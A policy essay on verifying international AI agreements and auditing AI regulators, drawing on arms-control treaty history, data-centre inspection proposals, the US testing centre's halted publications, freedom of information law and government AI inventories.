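Both countries agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. On August 8, 2022, the United States announced that it was sending a team again. The next day Russia exempted all of its sites. The treaty allowed temporary exemptions, but the negotiators had meant them for a particular facility in unusual circumstances, such as an air base during a military operation or a natural disaster. Russia argued that American visa and travel restrictions were keeping its own inspectors out, which the United States denied. The joint commission existed for disputes like this one, but Russia called off its November meeting four days before it was due to start and would not agree to another date.

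President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023 but promised to respect the limits on weapons. The United States responded in kind, withholding the twice-yearly database, notifications, visas for Russian inspectors and data from missile tests, according to the State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, defended these steps as upholding reciprocity.

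They did not bring Russia back, likely because they withdrew a right Russia had stopped using. According to the same fact sheet, Russia had not announced an inspection of its own since February 2020.

Without inspections, the United States knew less precisely how many warheads Russia had deployed. In its last declaration, Russia had reported 1,549, one below the limit. Satellites can count silos but cannot see how many warheads are inside a missile, so the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the limit in 2024, and judged that it might have gone slightly over for part of the year. The department was still highly confident that there had been no large-scale breach, which satellites and spies could rule out without Russia's help. An AI agreement would be harder to verify without inspections,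 because satellites can spot a data centre but cannot show what it computes.

New START expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had proposed that both sides keep to its limits for another year, but the United States never replied. Talks on a successor had not begun by late September, when the Kremlin said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), which falls far short of allowing inspectors into missile bases.

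### One treaty that is unequal and one that is equal on paper

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 openly gives its members unequal duties. Members without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all the nuclear material in their civilian programmes. They declare how much uranium and plutonium they have, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. The five members the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) have no such duty. Each has volunteered some civilian sites, from which the agency selects a few to inspect, but keeps its weapons and weapons plants closed to inspectors.

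The voluntary offers began as a response to a commercial complaint from West Germany and Japan, which worried in the 1960s that inspectors would carry industrial secrets to competitors and that only countries without nuclear weapons would bear this risk. In December 1967, President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to inspection too. The offer did little for verification, since everyone knew that the United States had nuclear weapons, but it put American firms in the same position as their German rivals.

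One-way inspection can still detect cheating. In 1992, the IAEA's samples from North Korea did not match the country's declared plutonium. The agency asked to see two waste sites, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency found the discrepancy without any inspections in return, though finding it did not stop North Korea from building a bomb.

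The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives all its members the same duties. They must declare and destroy any chemical weapons and accept routine inspections of their chemical industry. The United Nations had counted 4,007 of these inspections by September 2019. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state cannot refuse. The treaty organisation's Executive Council has twelve hours to block the request, which requires a three-quarters majority, according to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*.

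The host must let the inspectors in within 108 hours after they land. It may lock away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to testing whether a banned substance is present, so that inspectors do not learn the recipe for a legal one. In a large complex, the inspectors may have to choose buildings at random. A host that keeps a room closed must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question some other way.

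No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection. The United States accused Iran of violations for years without asking for one. In April 2018, the United States, Britain and France launched air strikes after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have demanded an inspection instead. Governments have clear reasons to hold back. The accuser has to reveal some of its intelligence, an inspection that found nothing would seem to clear the suspect, and the suspect could demand an inspection in return. Giving every government the same right to demand inspections may therefore have made that right harder to use. The threat of an inspection could still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure that.

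The equality is also weaker than it appears from the treaty text. The American law that implements the convention lets the President refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, an exception that the convention itself does not contain.

| Treaty | Who inspects | Same duties for all | What the inspected party can do about the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START | Each side inspects the other | Yes | Inspect in return; complain to the joint commission |
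| Non-Proliferation Treaty | IAEA | No | Reject individual inspectors; seek a seat on the agency's board |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The treaty organisation's inspectors | Yes, on paper | Seek a seat on the Executive Council; demand an inspection of the accuser |

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. From 1995 to 2001, its members negotiated a protocol that would have added them. Under the final draft, governments would have declared their biodefence programmes and certain high-risk laboratories. Inspectors would have visited some of these at random, under managed access, and any member could have requested an investigation of a suspicious site. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed.

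Mahley said that the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk and would not catch cheats. Both objections had some merit. Tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and staff can clean the tanks before inspectors arrive. A drug company's most valuable property may be a single strain of microbe, which an inspector could carry away on a swab. Even the minimum access inspectors needed was more than companies could safely give.

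American drug companies also had a bad experience with earlier inspections. Under a 1992 agreement between the United States, Britain and Russia, meant to settle doubts about the old Soviet germ programme, Russian inspectors visited plants that belonged to Pfizer. The American government got access to Russian sites in return, but Pfizer, which had no germ programme, gained nothing. Drug makers later lobbied against routine visits under the protocol.

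A government that argues for protecting its companies' secrets may also be protecting its own. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercial parts, to see how easily terrorists could do the same, and had tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials called the work defensive. It is hard to say how much these projects influenced the rejection, but declarations would have made them harder to hide.

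### Espionage in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and sent a commission, UNSCOM, to check that it did. UNSCOM oversaw the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons, but it depended on experts and equipment lent by governments, and one of them, the United States, used the inspections to spy. In March 1999 *The Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had hidden antennas in the commission's remote camera system and used them to intercept Iraqi military communications, without telling the commission.

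Iraq had lied to inspectors long before this, so espionage doesn't explain all of its obstruction. But Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports, which came out after inspections had ended, proved it partly right. Iraq stopped cooperating during 1998, the inspectors left that December, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq let none back in for almost four years. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were on the UN payroll. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but gave them none in return.

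New START's airport check would have given some protection against a hidden antenna, but Iraq, as a defeated country, could not insist on one. The case is a warning for AI because the main proposals for checking a data centre depend on attaching monitoring devices to it, and a device that can read a computer's traffic to check compliance can also read it for other reasons.

### How inspectors would check a data centre

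According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must confirm that AI chips are being used as declared and within the rules. They must also confirm that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres.

Inspectors can search for hidden computers by tracking chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that no one could remove any unnoticed. It also proposes monitoring the supply chain, because only a few factories make advanced chips, while a secret data centre could be anywhere. This could start immediately. Later, chips might report their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world, if engineers can stop owners from faking the reply.

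Inspectors will find it harder to establish what the chips are doing. One method resembles a financial audit. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a data centre has 10,000 chips, which can provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator declares every job, and inspectors confirm 6.8 million chip-hours. If a forbidden training run needs a million, it cannot fit into the 400,000 that remain unconfirmed. But three such data centres would have 1.2 million unconfirmed chip-hours between them, enough for the run. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so inspectors may have to include fairly small sites and add up the unconfirmed chip-hours from all of them.

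To confirm the declared jobs, inspectors would re-run a sample and compare the results. If 20 of 1,000 declared jobs are false, re-running 100 at random will catch at least one of them about 88 percent of the time. As with the missile lists, the operator must declare every job before it learns which ones the inspectors will choose. Re-running a job requires its code and data, so inspectors would have to use computers that both sides trust not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve.

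They also describe a simpler check that needs no access to code. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips so that, say, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything else. Text answers to customers would fit through the slow connection, but the much larger volume of data that chips share in training would not. Inspectors would then only need to check the cables.

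Since each method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which could in time verify compliance on its own:

- security features in the chips that log what they do
- taps on the network cables between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- confidential programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

The last three are available now, but they depend on how willing people are to talk and how well those people lie. A determined state could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until much more research is done. Baker and colleagues also warn that the system could leak secrets and concentrate power. They propose that both sides vet the monitoring devices, similar to the New START airport check. If a device could also switch chips off, they suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

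In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues are more cautious about the present. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. States would need special monitoring hardware and a shared data centre, checked by both sides, where software could test secret material without showing it to anyone. Even then, they expect only limited verification of AI in weapons, because a drone moves around and its owner will not let a rival take it apart.

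Scher and Thiergart sound more hopeful because they assume strong political will and think that physical access can often make up for missing technology. The history of the treaties gives some reason to doubt this, since governments that would not let inspectors see an uncovered warhead are unlikely to hand over the code of a military model. Counting chips seems realistic now, but re-running secret jobs probably has to wait for the shared data centre.

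### The first pilots

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) describes these as tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary. Willison (2026) reports that the letter had 1,324 signatures by August 2, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories were asking for the means to check companies like their own, so the idea is harder to dismiss as an outsider's misunderstanding of the business. The letter leaves open whether government projects would also have to slow down.

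The tools are at an early stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two projects. Amodo, a British engineering firm, is building a pilot that taps the network of one rack of Nvidia H200 chips and recomputes some of the work. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures, so outsiders can judge the equipment without relying on its maker.

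Amodo's head, Tom Milton, estimates that only about 15 engineers worldwide work on this full time and that total spending so far is under £15 million. Milton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* discloses the firm's commercial interest in a bigger budget, but even if the true figures were several times higher, the field would still be tiny compared with the industry it is meant to inspect.

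Milton also points to the mock weapons inspections that Britain held at its own sensitive sites around 1988 to 1990 to find out whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. A government could do the same with its own AI clusters today, without a treaty or a rival's consent, and it would learn which of its objections to inspection were well founded.

### Whether the treaties are a good model for regulators

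All of these proposals could apply to government projects. Scher and Thiergart focus mainly on state-backed development but say that many of the same methods work on companies. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover it. Baker and colleagues include limits on military AI among the rules that inspectors might check. MIRI's draft agreement would count government chips along with everyone else's.

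However, the outsiders in these plans are other governments. If the United States and China adopted such a plan, a Chinese inspector might learn things about an American government cluster that American voters never would. Some arms control thinkers have wanted citizens to report treaty breaches directly, but the whistleblower programmes that Baker and colleagues propose would be non-public.

The comparison is even weaker within one country. If one New START member refused inspections, the other could refuse them in return. A company that thinks its regulator is hiding something can't bar the regulator in response, although where testing is voluntary, as in Britain, it can stop handing over its models. That may make officials more considerate towards the company, but it reduces public oversight of the company without increasing oversight of the government. Baker and colleagues point out that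 a treaty can treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as nuclear inspectors already tend to do. Domestic AI laws treat a company's refusal this way, but hardly ever an agency's.

Losing the ability to retaliate may matter less than it seems. Retaliation failed to rescue New START, and fear of it probably discouraged governments from using challenge inspections. A regulated company is in much the same position as a non-nuclear state inspected by the IAEA. The state cannot inspect the agency, but it can object to a particular inspector, shield what is irrelevant to the inspection and help choose the agency's board. These protections can go too far when an industry is inspected, since companies that choose their regulator's board will probably choose a lenient one.

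New START's inspection procedures are easier to borrow, because most of them would work even if the inspections were not reciprocal. An AI inspector could arrive with a written question, let the company examine the monitoring equipment, and sign a report, with a copy for each side. The agency could not then deny to the company that it had seen a dangerous result. But the company has reason to keep quiet about such a result, and an agency that did nothing about it may too, so someone independent of both would also need a copy.

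## Making the regulator's own conduct auditable

Outsiders can obtain an inspection report only if the agency has written one, and an agency can avoid awkward questions by writing little down. Rules on an agency's conduct therefore have to start by specifying which records it must create. A testing body that cannot punish anyone needs such rules too, because ministers and companies rely on its findings.

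### What to record and when to publish it

A body that tests AI models should keep seven kinds of record. It could publish each one promptly or after a delay, or show it only to a reviewer outside the agency who has permission to see secrets.

| Record | For prompt publication | For delay | For a cleared reviewer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | People may already be using the model | The developer needs time to fix a flaw | The result includes a working attack |
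| Test methods | Other scientists can find mistakes | Developers could train models on questions still in use | Some questions about weapons are dangerous in themselves |
| Access agreements with developers | Readers learn whether a developer can block a report | Talks with other developers are still going on | The text describes how the developer guards its model |
| Meetings | The public learns who spoke to officials before a decision | Officials may speak more freely | Someone presented secret intelligence |
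| Staff interests | A conflict matters most before the decision | Very little | Junior staff have a claim to privacy |
| Decisions not to act | Others can still object | An investigation is still open | The reason depends on intelligence |
| The agency's own errors | Others may be relying on a wrong result | The agency needs time to find the cause | The error exposed a weakness that nobody has fixed |

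An agency can combine these options for a single test. It could announce at once that it had found a serious problem, withhold the technical report until the developer had fixed the problem, and show only the reviewer the prompts that produced instructions for a weapon. Security researchers who find software flaws often give the maker 90 days before they publish. The agency should likewise commit in advance to a publication date.

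Access agreements deserve more attention than they get. When the American testing centre signed its first ones, with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, it did not say in its press release whether a company could delay or veto a report. Outsiders need to know this because the absence of a bad report is not reassuring if the company can veto one.

Decisions not to act are the hardest to record, since an agency declines to do many things every day. A duty to record them needs a trigger, such as a test result above a set threshold or a written recommendation from the agency's own staff. In American car regulation, a petition can be the trigger. Anyone may ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate a defect, and if the agency refuses, it must publish its reasons in the government's official journal. By contrast, the Food and Drug Administration generally kept its letters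 rejecting new drugs confidential until July 2025, when it published more than 200 of them.

Agencies can also report their own errors quickly. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention discovered that one of its laboratories might have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax, and about a month later it published an account of its mistakes. An agency that tests AI models will probably err most often by underestimating a model, because its staff did not find the prompts that bring out the model's full ability. If the agency corrects such a finding only internally, other governments may keep relying on the old one.

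### What publication did to the Federal Reserve's meetings

People may talk differently in meetings when they know outsiders will read what they say. The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Its staff taped meetings to help them write the minutes, and most members believed nobody kept the transcripts. Under pressure from Congress, chairman Alan Greenspan acknowledged in October 1993 that the transcripts existed, and the committee soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

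Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, studied 149 meetings under Greenspan between 1987 and 2006. They used software that groups words into topics to measure what each member talked about. They then tested whether new members changed more after 1993 than experienced ones, on the theory that newcomers care more about how they will look because they still have reputations to make. A simple comparison of before and after would prove little, because much else changed after 1993.

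The newcomers did change more. When discussing the state of the economy, they cited more figures and covered more topics, which suggests that they prepared better. When debating interest rates, they took less part in the back-and-forth, which suggests that they were more reluctant to contradict anyone. To weigh discipline against conformity, Hansen, McMahon and Prat measured how much other members took up the topics a colleague had raised. The newcomers' influence grew after 1993, and the researchers conclude that discipline was the stronger effect.

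Influence is only a rough sign of good decisions, though. In a 2008 study of the same change, Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals. That would be a serious problem for a testing body, where the one evaluator who thinks a model is dangerous may be the most worth hearing.

The two findings suggest treating evidence and debate differently. Soon after a decision, a testing body could publish the analysis each evaluator brought to the meeting, but withhold the transcript of the debate for longer. It could also let anyone who disagrees file a signed dissent. Five years would be too long a delay for AI, since few models stay in use that long, but a year might be enough.

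### CAISSI stops publishing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had no such duties in 2026 and quickly stopped publishing evaluations. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It had published evaluations of named models, including the Chinese company DeepSeek's, most recently in May 2026.

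In June *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the President's new executive order on AI. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources, so the public learned of the pause only through a leak.

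The *Journal* linked the pause to fears that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman called the President's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort". Fear of misuse is a good reason to withhold a working attack or a precise account of how a safeguard fails, but not to withhold a comparison of American and Chinese models or the fact that a test took place.

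Ted Budd, a Republican senator, took a similar view in a June 26 letter to the White House (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Budd agreed that the National Security Agency (NSA) should take part in testing, but asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the reports on DeepSeek's security flaws had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

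The White House finished the order's testing framework by August 1, but the centre was still publishing nothing in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. In August, some members of Congress had begun asking why it wasn't publishing.

Meanwhile, the government was making large decisions about the same models. On June 12 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency in charge of export controls, gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bureau lifted the controls on June 30. This account comes from *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that was suing the government. Because the department's own testers were silent, outsiders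 had no official test results to judge the suspension or its end.

### The budget and the line to the White House

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Commerce Department hired a director in April and fired that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. A centre this small can't test many models, and preparing reports for publication takes staff time away from testing.

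In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre. If so, Cairncross already had this invitation when he told the centre to stop publishing. The informal reporting line that the Associated Press described in November seems to be part of the same shift.

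A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. The concern is reasonable, because a worrying test result is of little use if it takes weeks to reach anyone who can respond. Others argue that being close to the President could give the centre a higher profile and perhaps more money. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute findings to please the AI industry, whose influence over its overseers is a wider problem.

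Both sides could be right. Outsiders would easily see a bigger budget in the next round of federal spending, but they could not detect an altered finding, because they cannot compare the testers' draft with what reached the President's advisers. The centre could stay close to the White House and still be auditable. Commerce could publish a memo naming the person the centre reports to. The centre could log every White House request to change, delay or withhold a result, and keep the original version with the entry. The department's inspector general could then check the log, even if it were too secret to publish.

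### The scientific integrity policy

The centre's scientists also lost a written protection on August 19, 2026, when the Commerce Department replaced its January 2025 policy without announcing it. The old version had promised that nobody would suppress, delay or alter scientific findings for political purposes, and NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* found that the new one omits that promise. The policy applies to every agency in the department, including NIST and therefore CAISSI. Most critics were thinking of the Census Bureau, which had published a disputed report on voting by noncitizens the day before the change.

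Platypus Economics, an economics newsletter, compared the two versions of the policy. Under the old one, a full-time career official with scientific credentials handled complaints, scientists could put a differing opinion on record, and the department published a yearly report on complaints and investigations. Under the new one, any senior employee can handle complaints, reporting to the Deputy Secretary, a political appointee. Scientists no longer have a formal way to record dissent, and confidential reports twice a year have replaced the public one.

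The newsletter also gives the best case for the change. The new policy defines fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, sets deadlines for investigating them and allows punishments up to dismissal. The policy took effect on the same day as a new order on "Gold Standard Science", according to a Commerce Department list of changes. The President's executive order on that subject requires agencies to put a senior appointee in charge of enforcement. An elected government can reasonably want someone answerable to it to discipline a scientist who invents data, but a political appointee is badly placed to investigate a complaint that political appointees interfered.

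Removing a ban on interference doesn't prove that anyone has interfered, and neither NPR nor the newsletter reported an altered AI test. The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis still have some protection, because a separate federal regulation requires statistical agencies to be free from undue influence. CAISSI is not a statistical agency, so its staff have less protection. In 2025 Lutnick called the independence of federal statistical agencies "nonsense", according to a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

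### The unpublished testing framework

The White House also did not publish the finished framework for the voluntary early access that the June order invites. Under the order, developers who take part give the government up to 30 days with a model, and selected "trusted partners" get it before the general public. An official told Axios that the fact that something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast [it] to everyone".

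*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of the framework. The tests and the thresholds that determine which models it covers were classified, but the framework itself was not. There is some justification for keeping the thresholds secret, because a developer who knew them could train a model to score just below them. Publishing the rules on how long a review lasts, who carries it out and how a company becomes a trusted partner would not help developers avoid coverage in this way. A smaller developer could not know whether its next model would be covered, and state legislators had to vote on their own AI standards without seeing the federal ones.

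The rest of what the public knows comes from people briefed on White House meetings, who told Axios that the framework leaves out models whose weights anyone can download, that the government would hold each model in a high-security environment and log access to it, and that officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review. The Federation of American Scientists, in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, points out that the June order lets the NSA's director both set the standard and make the final decision on which models meet it. If the director misapplied the standard, outsiders would have nothing to compare the decision with.

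Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on August 7 and sued them on September 1. Two weeks later it received 132 pages from the White House science office, nearly all of them blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) learned little from them except that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions. The two sides reached an agreement later in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

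The refusal came on October 30 in a letter from Cairncross's office, written on behalf of all four agencies. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the records that the agencies withheld in full:

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security; a cybersecurity statute; internal deliberation |
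| A May draft of an executive order, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security; the same statute; confidential business information |

The national security claim is hard to reconcile with what officials said in August, since that exemption protects only classified records. Officials may have classified the framework after the request arrived, which the classification rules have allowed with a senior official's approval, or the official who spoke to Axios may have been wrong. How an outsider could test such a claim is a separate question. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal. Customers of the participating companies still do not know the rules, though the companies presumably do.

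### How freedom of information law works in practice

The lawsuit followed the usual course under the American Freedom of Information Act. A requester must describe the records well enough for staff to find them. The agency has ten calendar days to decide whether to process an urgent request ahead of others. It normally has twenty working days to answer a request, and can add ten more in unusual circumstances. It must release any part of a record that it can separate from the exempt parts. Since 2016, it has generally been allowed to withhold information only if it foresees some harm from releasing it.

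A requester normally has to appeal within the agency before challenging a refusal in court. The government then usually has to give the judge an index describing each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. The judge decides afresh whether the agency can withhold the records and may read them in private.

The act covers agencies but not the President's closest advisers. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that Cairncross's and Kratsios's offices both count as agencies, and notes that Cairncross's office has proposed its own freedom of information rules. A federal appeals court ruled in 1996 that the National Security Council is not an agency under the act. If CAISSI's officials moved there instead, the public could no longer use the act to request records of their work there.

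Agencies often miss their deadlines. They received about 1.5 million FOIA requests in the 2024 fiscal year, a record, and ended it with a backlog of about 267,000, a third more than the year before, according to the Justice Department's summary. FOIA Advisor reports that in February 2026 a judge let the FDA postpone one response because a Texas court had ordered it to release up to 180,000 pages a month in another case. Cairncross's office cited "limited resources" as its reason for needing more than twenty days to answer Protect Democracy.

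The official figures on refusals look much better than the figures on delay. Agencies release at least some records in over 90% of the requests that the Justice Department includes in its release rate. But the rate leaves out requests that agencies close because they found no records. It also counts partial releases, which can be nearly worthless, and would include the 132 blacked-out pages.

Journalists and campaigners are also a minority of the people who use the law at many agencies. *FOIA, Inc.* (2016), by the law professor Margaret Kwoka, examined several agencies' request logs. Commercial requesters sent about 69 percent of the requests to the Securities and Exchange Commission and about 75 percent of those to the FDA. Some were companies looking for information about rivals, and others collected records in bulk to resell.

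Commercial requests can serve the public too, for example when a company learns of safety problems at a competitor's factory. But they take up staff time, and an AI regulator should expect many of them from rival developers, investors and law firms. Kwoka recommends that agencies publish the records that businesses keep requesting, so that nobody has to ask. A testing body could do this by publishing a register of its tests and access agreements. The register would also help journalists who don't know what to request because even the existence of a test is secret.

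### Publication in Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute publishes far more than CAISI now does. In May 2024 it released results for five models, identified only by colour names. Readers learned that simple tricks could defeat the safeguards on all five, but not which companies had made them. Later that year it and the American centre published joint reports on named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It also gives away Inspect, the software it uses for many of its tests, so other scientists can repeat some of the work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 draws on tests of more than 30 models, which is useful for seeing how fast abilities are growing but less useful for a customer choosing between two products.

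The institute's larger budget surely helps, but its publishing is still voluntary. CAISSI had much the same freedom until June, and an instruction from a few officials was enough to end its reports. A British minister could end the institute's reports in the same way.

The EU AI Office has clearer duties about procedure but doesn't have to publish its evaluations. It released successive drafts of its code of practice for about a thousand participants to comment on. Since January 2025, Commission officials with management posts have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists, so outsiders can see which developers met the office's managers. Anyone living in the EU can also request documents. The Commission normally has fifteen working days to answer and can take fifteen more. A person it refuses can apply again and then go to the European Ombudsman or the courts. However, the law makes exceptions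 to protect commercial interests and the purpose of inspections and investigations, unless a public interest in disclosure overrides them. These exceptions could cover most of what the office learns about a model.

The AI Act also lets the office decide not to act without publicly explaining why. A panel of independent scientists can send it a formal alert if they suspect that a model poses a serious risk. The office must tell a board of national representatives about any measures it takes in response, but it does not have to publish a reason if it takes none. The EU could close this gap by requiring a public answer to every alert within, say, three months. American drivers already get roughly the same when they petition the car safety regulator.

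## Opening governments' own AI projects to checks

Governments both regulate and use AI. Tax offices use it to pick returns for audit, and armies use it to pick targets. Some public bodies also train models. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released a language model, Apertus, with its weights, code and documentation of its training data, so that anyone could examine how they had built it. Few government projects are this open, and outsiders usually have to piece together what they can from several kinds of record.

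### Where the records come from

A public inventory lists the AI systems an agency uses and the purpose of each. It is the most basic record because people cannot ask about a system they do not know exists.

Before an agency starts using an AI system, an impact assessment sets out whom the system could harm and how the agency will prevent that. Canada has required these from federal departments since 2019. Officials who want to automate a decision about people answer a questionnaire, which gives the system an impact level from one to four. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. Departments publish the results, but they answer the questions themselves, usually after deciding that they want the system.

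Governments keep procurement records because they have to account for what they spend. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, used a new five-year contract to report that the Pentagon planned to give thousands of people at five military commands access to Maven, its targeting software. Such a record shows the supplier and the term, but little about how well the product works, and it may omit what is inside the product. The Maven contract was with the software company Palantir, so nobody could have learned from it that Anthropic's model Claude would later run within Maven.

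Legislatures can order agencies to report to them. The Pentagon must send Congress a yearly report on civilian casualties and, until 2029, a yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Maven system suggests targets for people to approve, so the report on autonomous weapons probably doesn't cover it.

Inspectors general are internal watchdogs who can read secret files. The US defence secretary may cite national security to block an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general, but the inspector must then tell Congress within 30 days. This is a good rule for any secret programme, because it creates a record whenever an investigation is blocked.

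### The American inventories

US federal agencies have had to publish inventories of their AI since a 2020 executive order, which Congress later backed with a law. The latest combined list came out on April 14, 2026. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, of which 445 are "high-impact", meaning they strongly affect people's rights or safety. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, about half of the total.

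Even the growth rate is uncertain. Government Executive puts it at 105 percent, from 1,757 uses in 2024, while Brookings puts it at 69 percent. They differ because 1,757 is an early count from December 2024. By late January 2025, the *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, collected by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), had reached 2,133. The lower rate is fairer because much of the apparent surge was late reporting.

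The list has larger gaps. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report ordinary commercial products in consolidated form, so an agency can certify that its staff use an off-the-shelf chatbot without describing each use. Brookings adds that the entries are self-reported and inconsistent, that some lack an ID number for tracking a system from year to year, and that the list leaves out AI used by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team.

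Some agencies have also left many AI uses off their public inventories, or published no inventory at all. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reports in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the tax service had 126 active AI uses in June 2025. Of these, 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. MeriTalk reports that, according to another GAO audit, the Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, though the law required one. Its first inventory, published in March 2026, had seven entries.

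GAO's broadest check of the inventories, in 2023, covered 23 civilian agencies. GAO compared what they had reported with what the rules required, and told fifteen of them to add missing information or correct their data. This method is better at finding incomplete entries than unlisted systems. To find unlisted systems, an auditor could compare the inventory with the agency's contracts, software licences and network traffic.

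### The British records

Britain asks for fewer entries but more detail. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public body publishes a record explaining what each tool does, who supplied it, what data it uses and what part a person plays in the decision. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. It became mandatory for central government in 2024, but departments were slow to comply. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, admitted in an interview quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent" about algorithms.

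The number of records has since grown. The UK government (2025) counted 59 in May 2025, and Tesseract Academy later counted 136 from 73 public bodies, though its count is undated. By the end of 2025, departments had published a record for every tool covered by the rules that they had identified by March 2025. That claim depends on how thoroughly they searched, and it doesn't cover tools they adopted later or the many agencies attached to departments.

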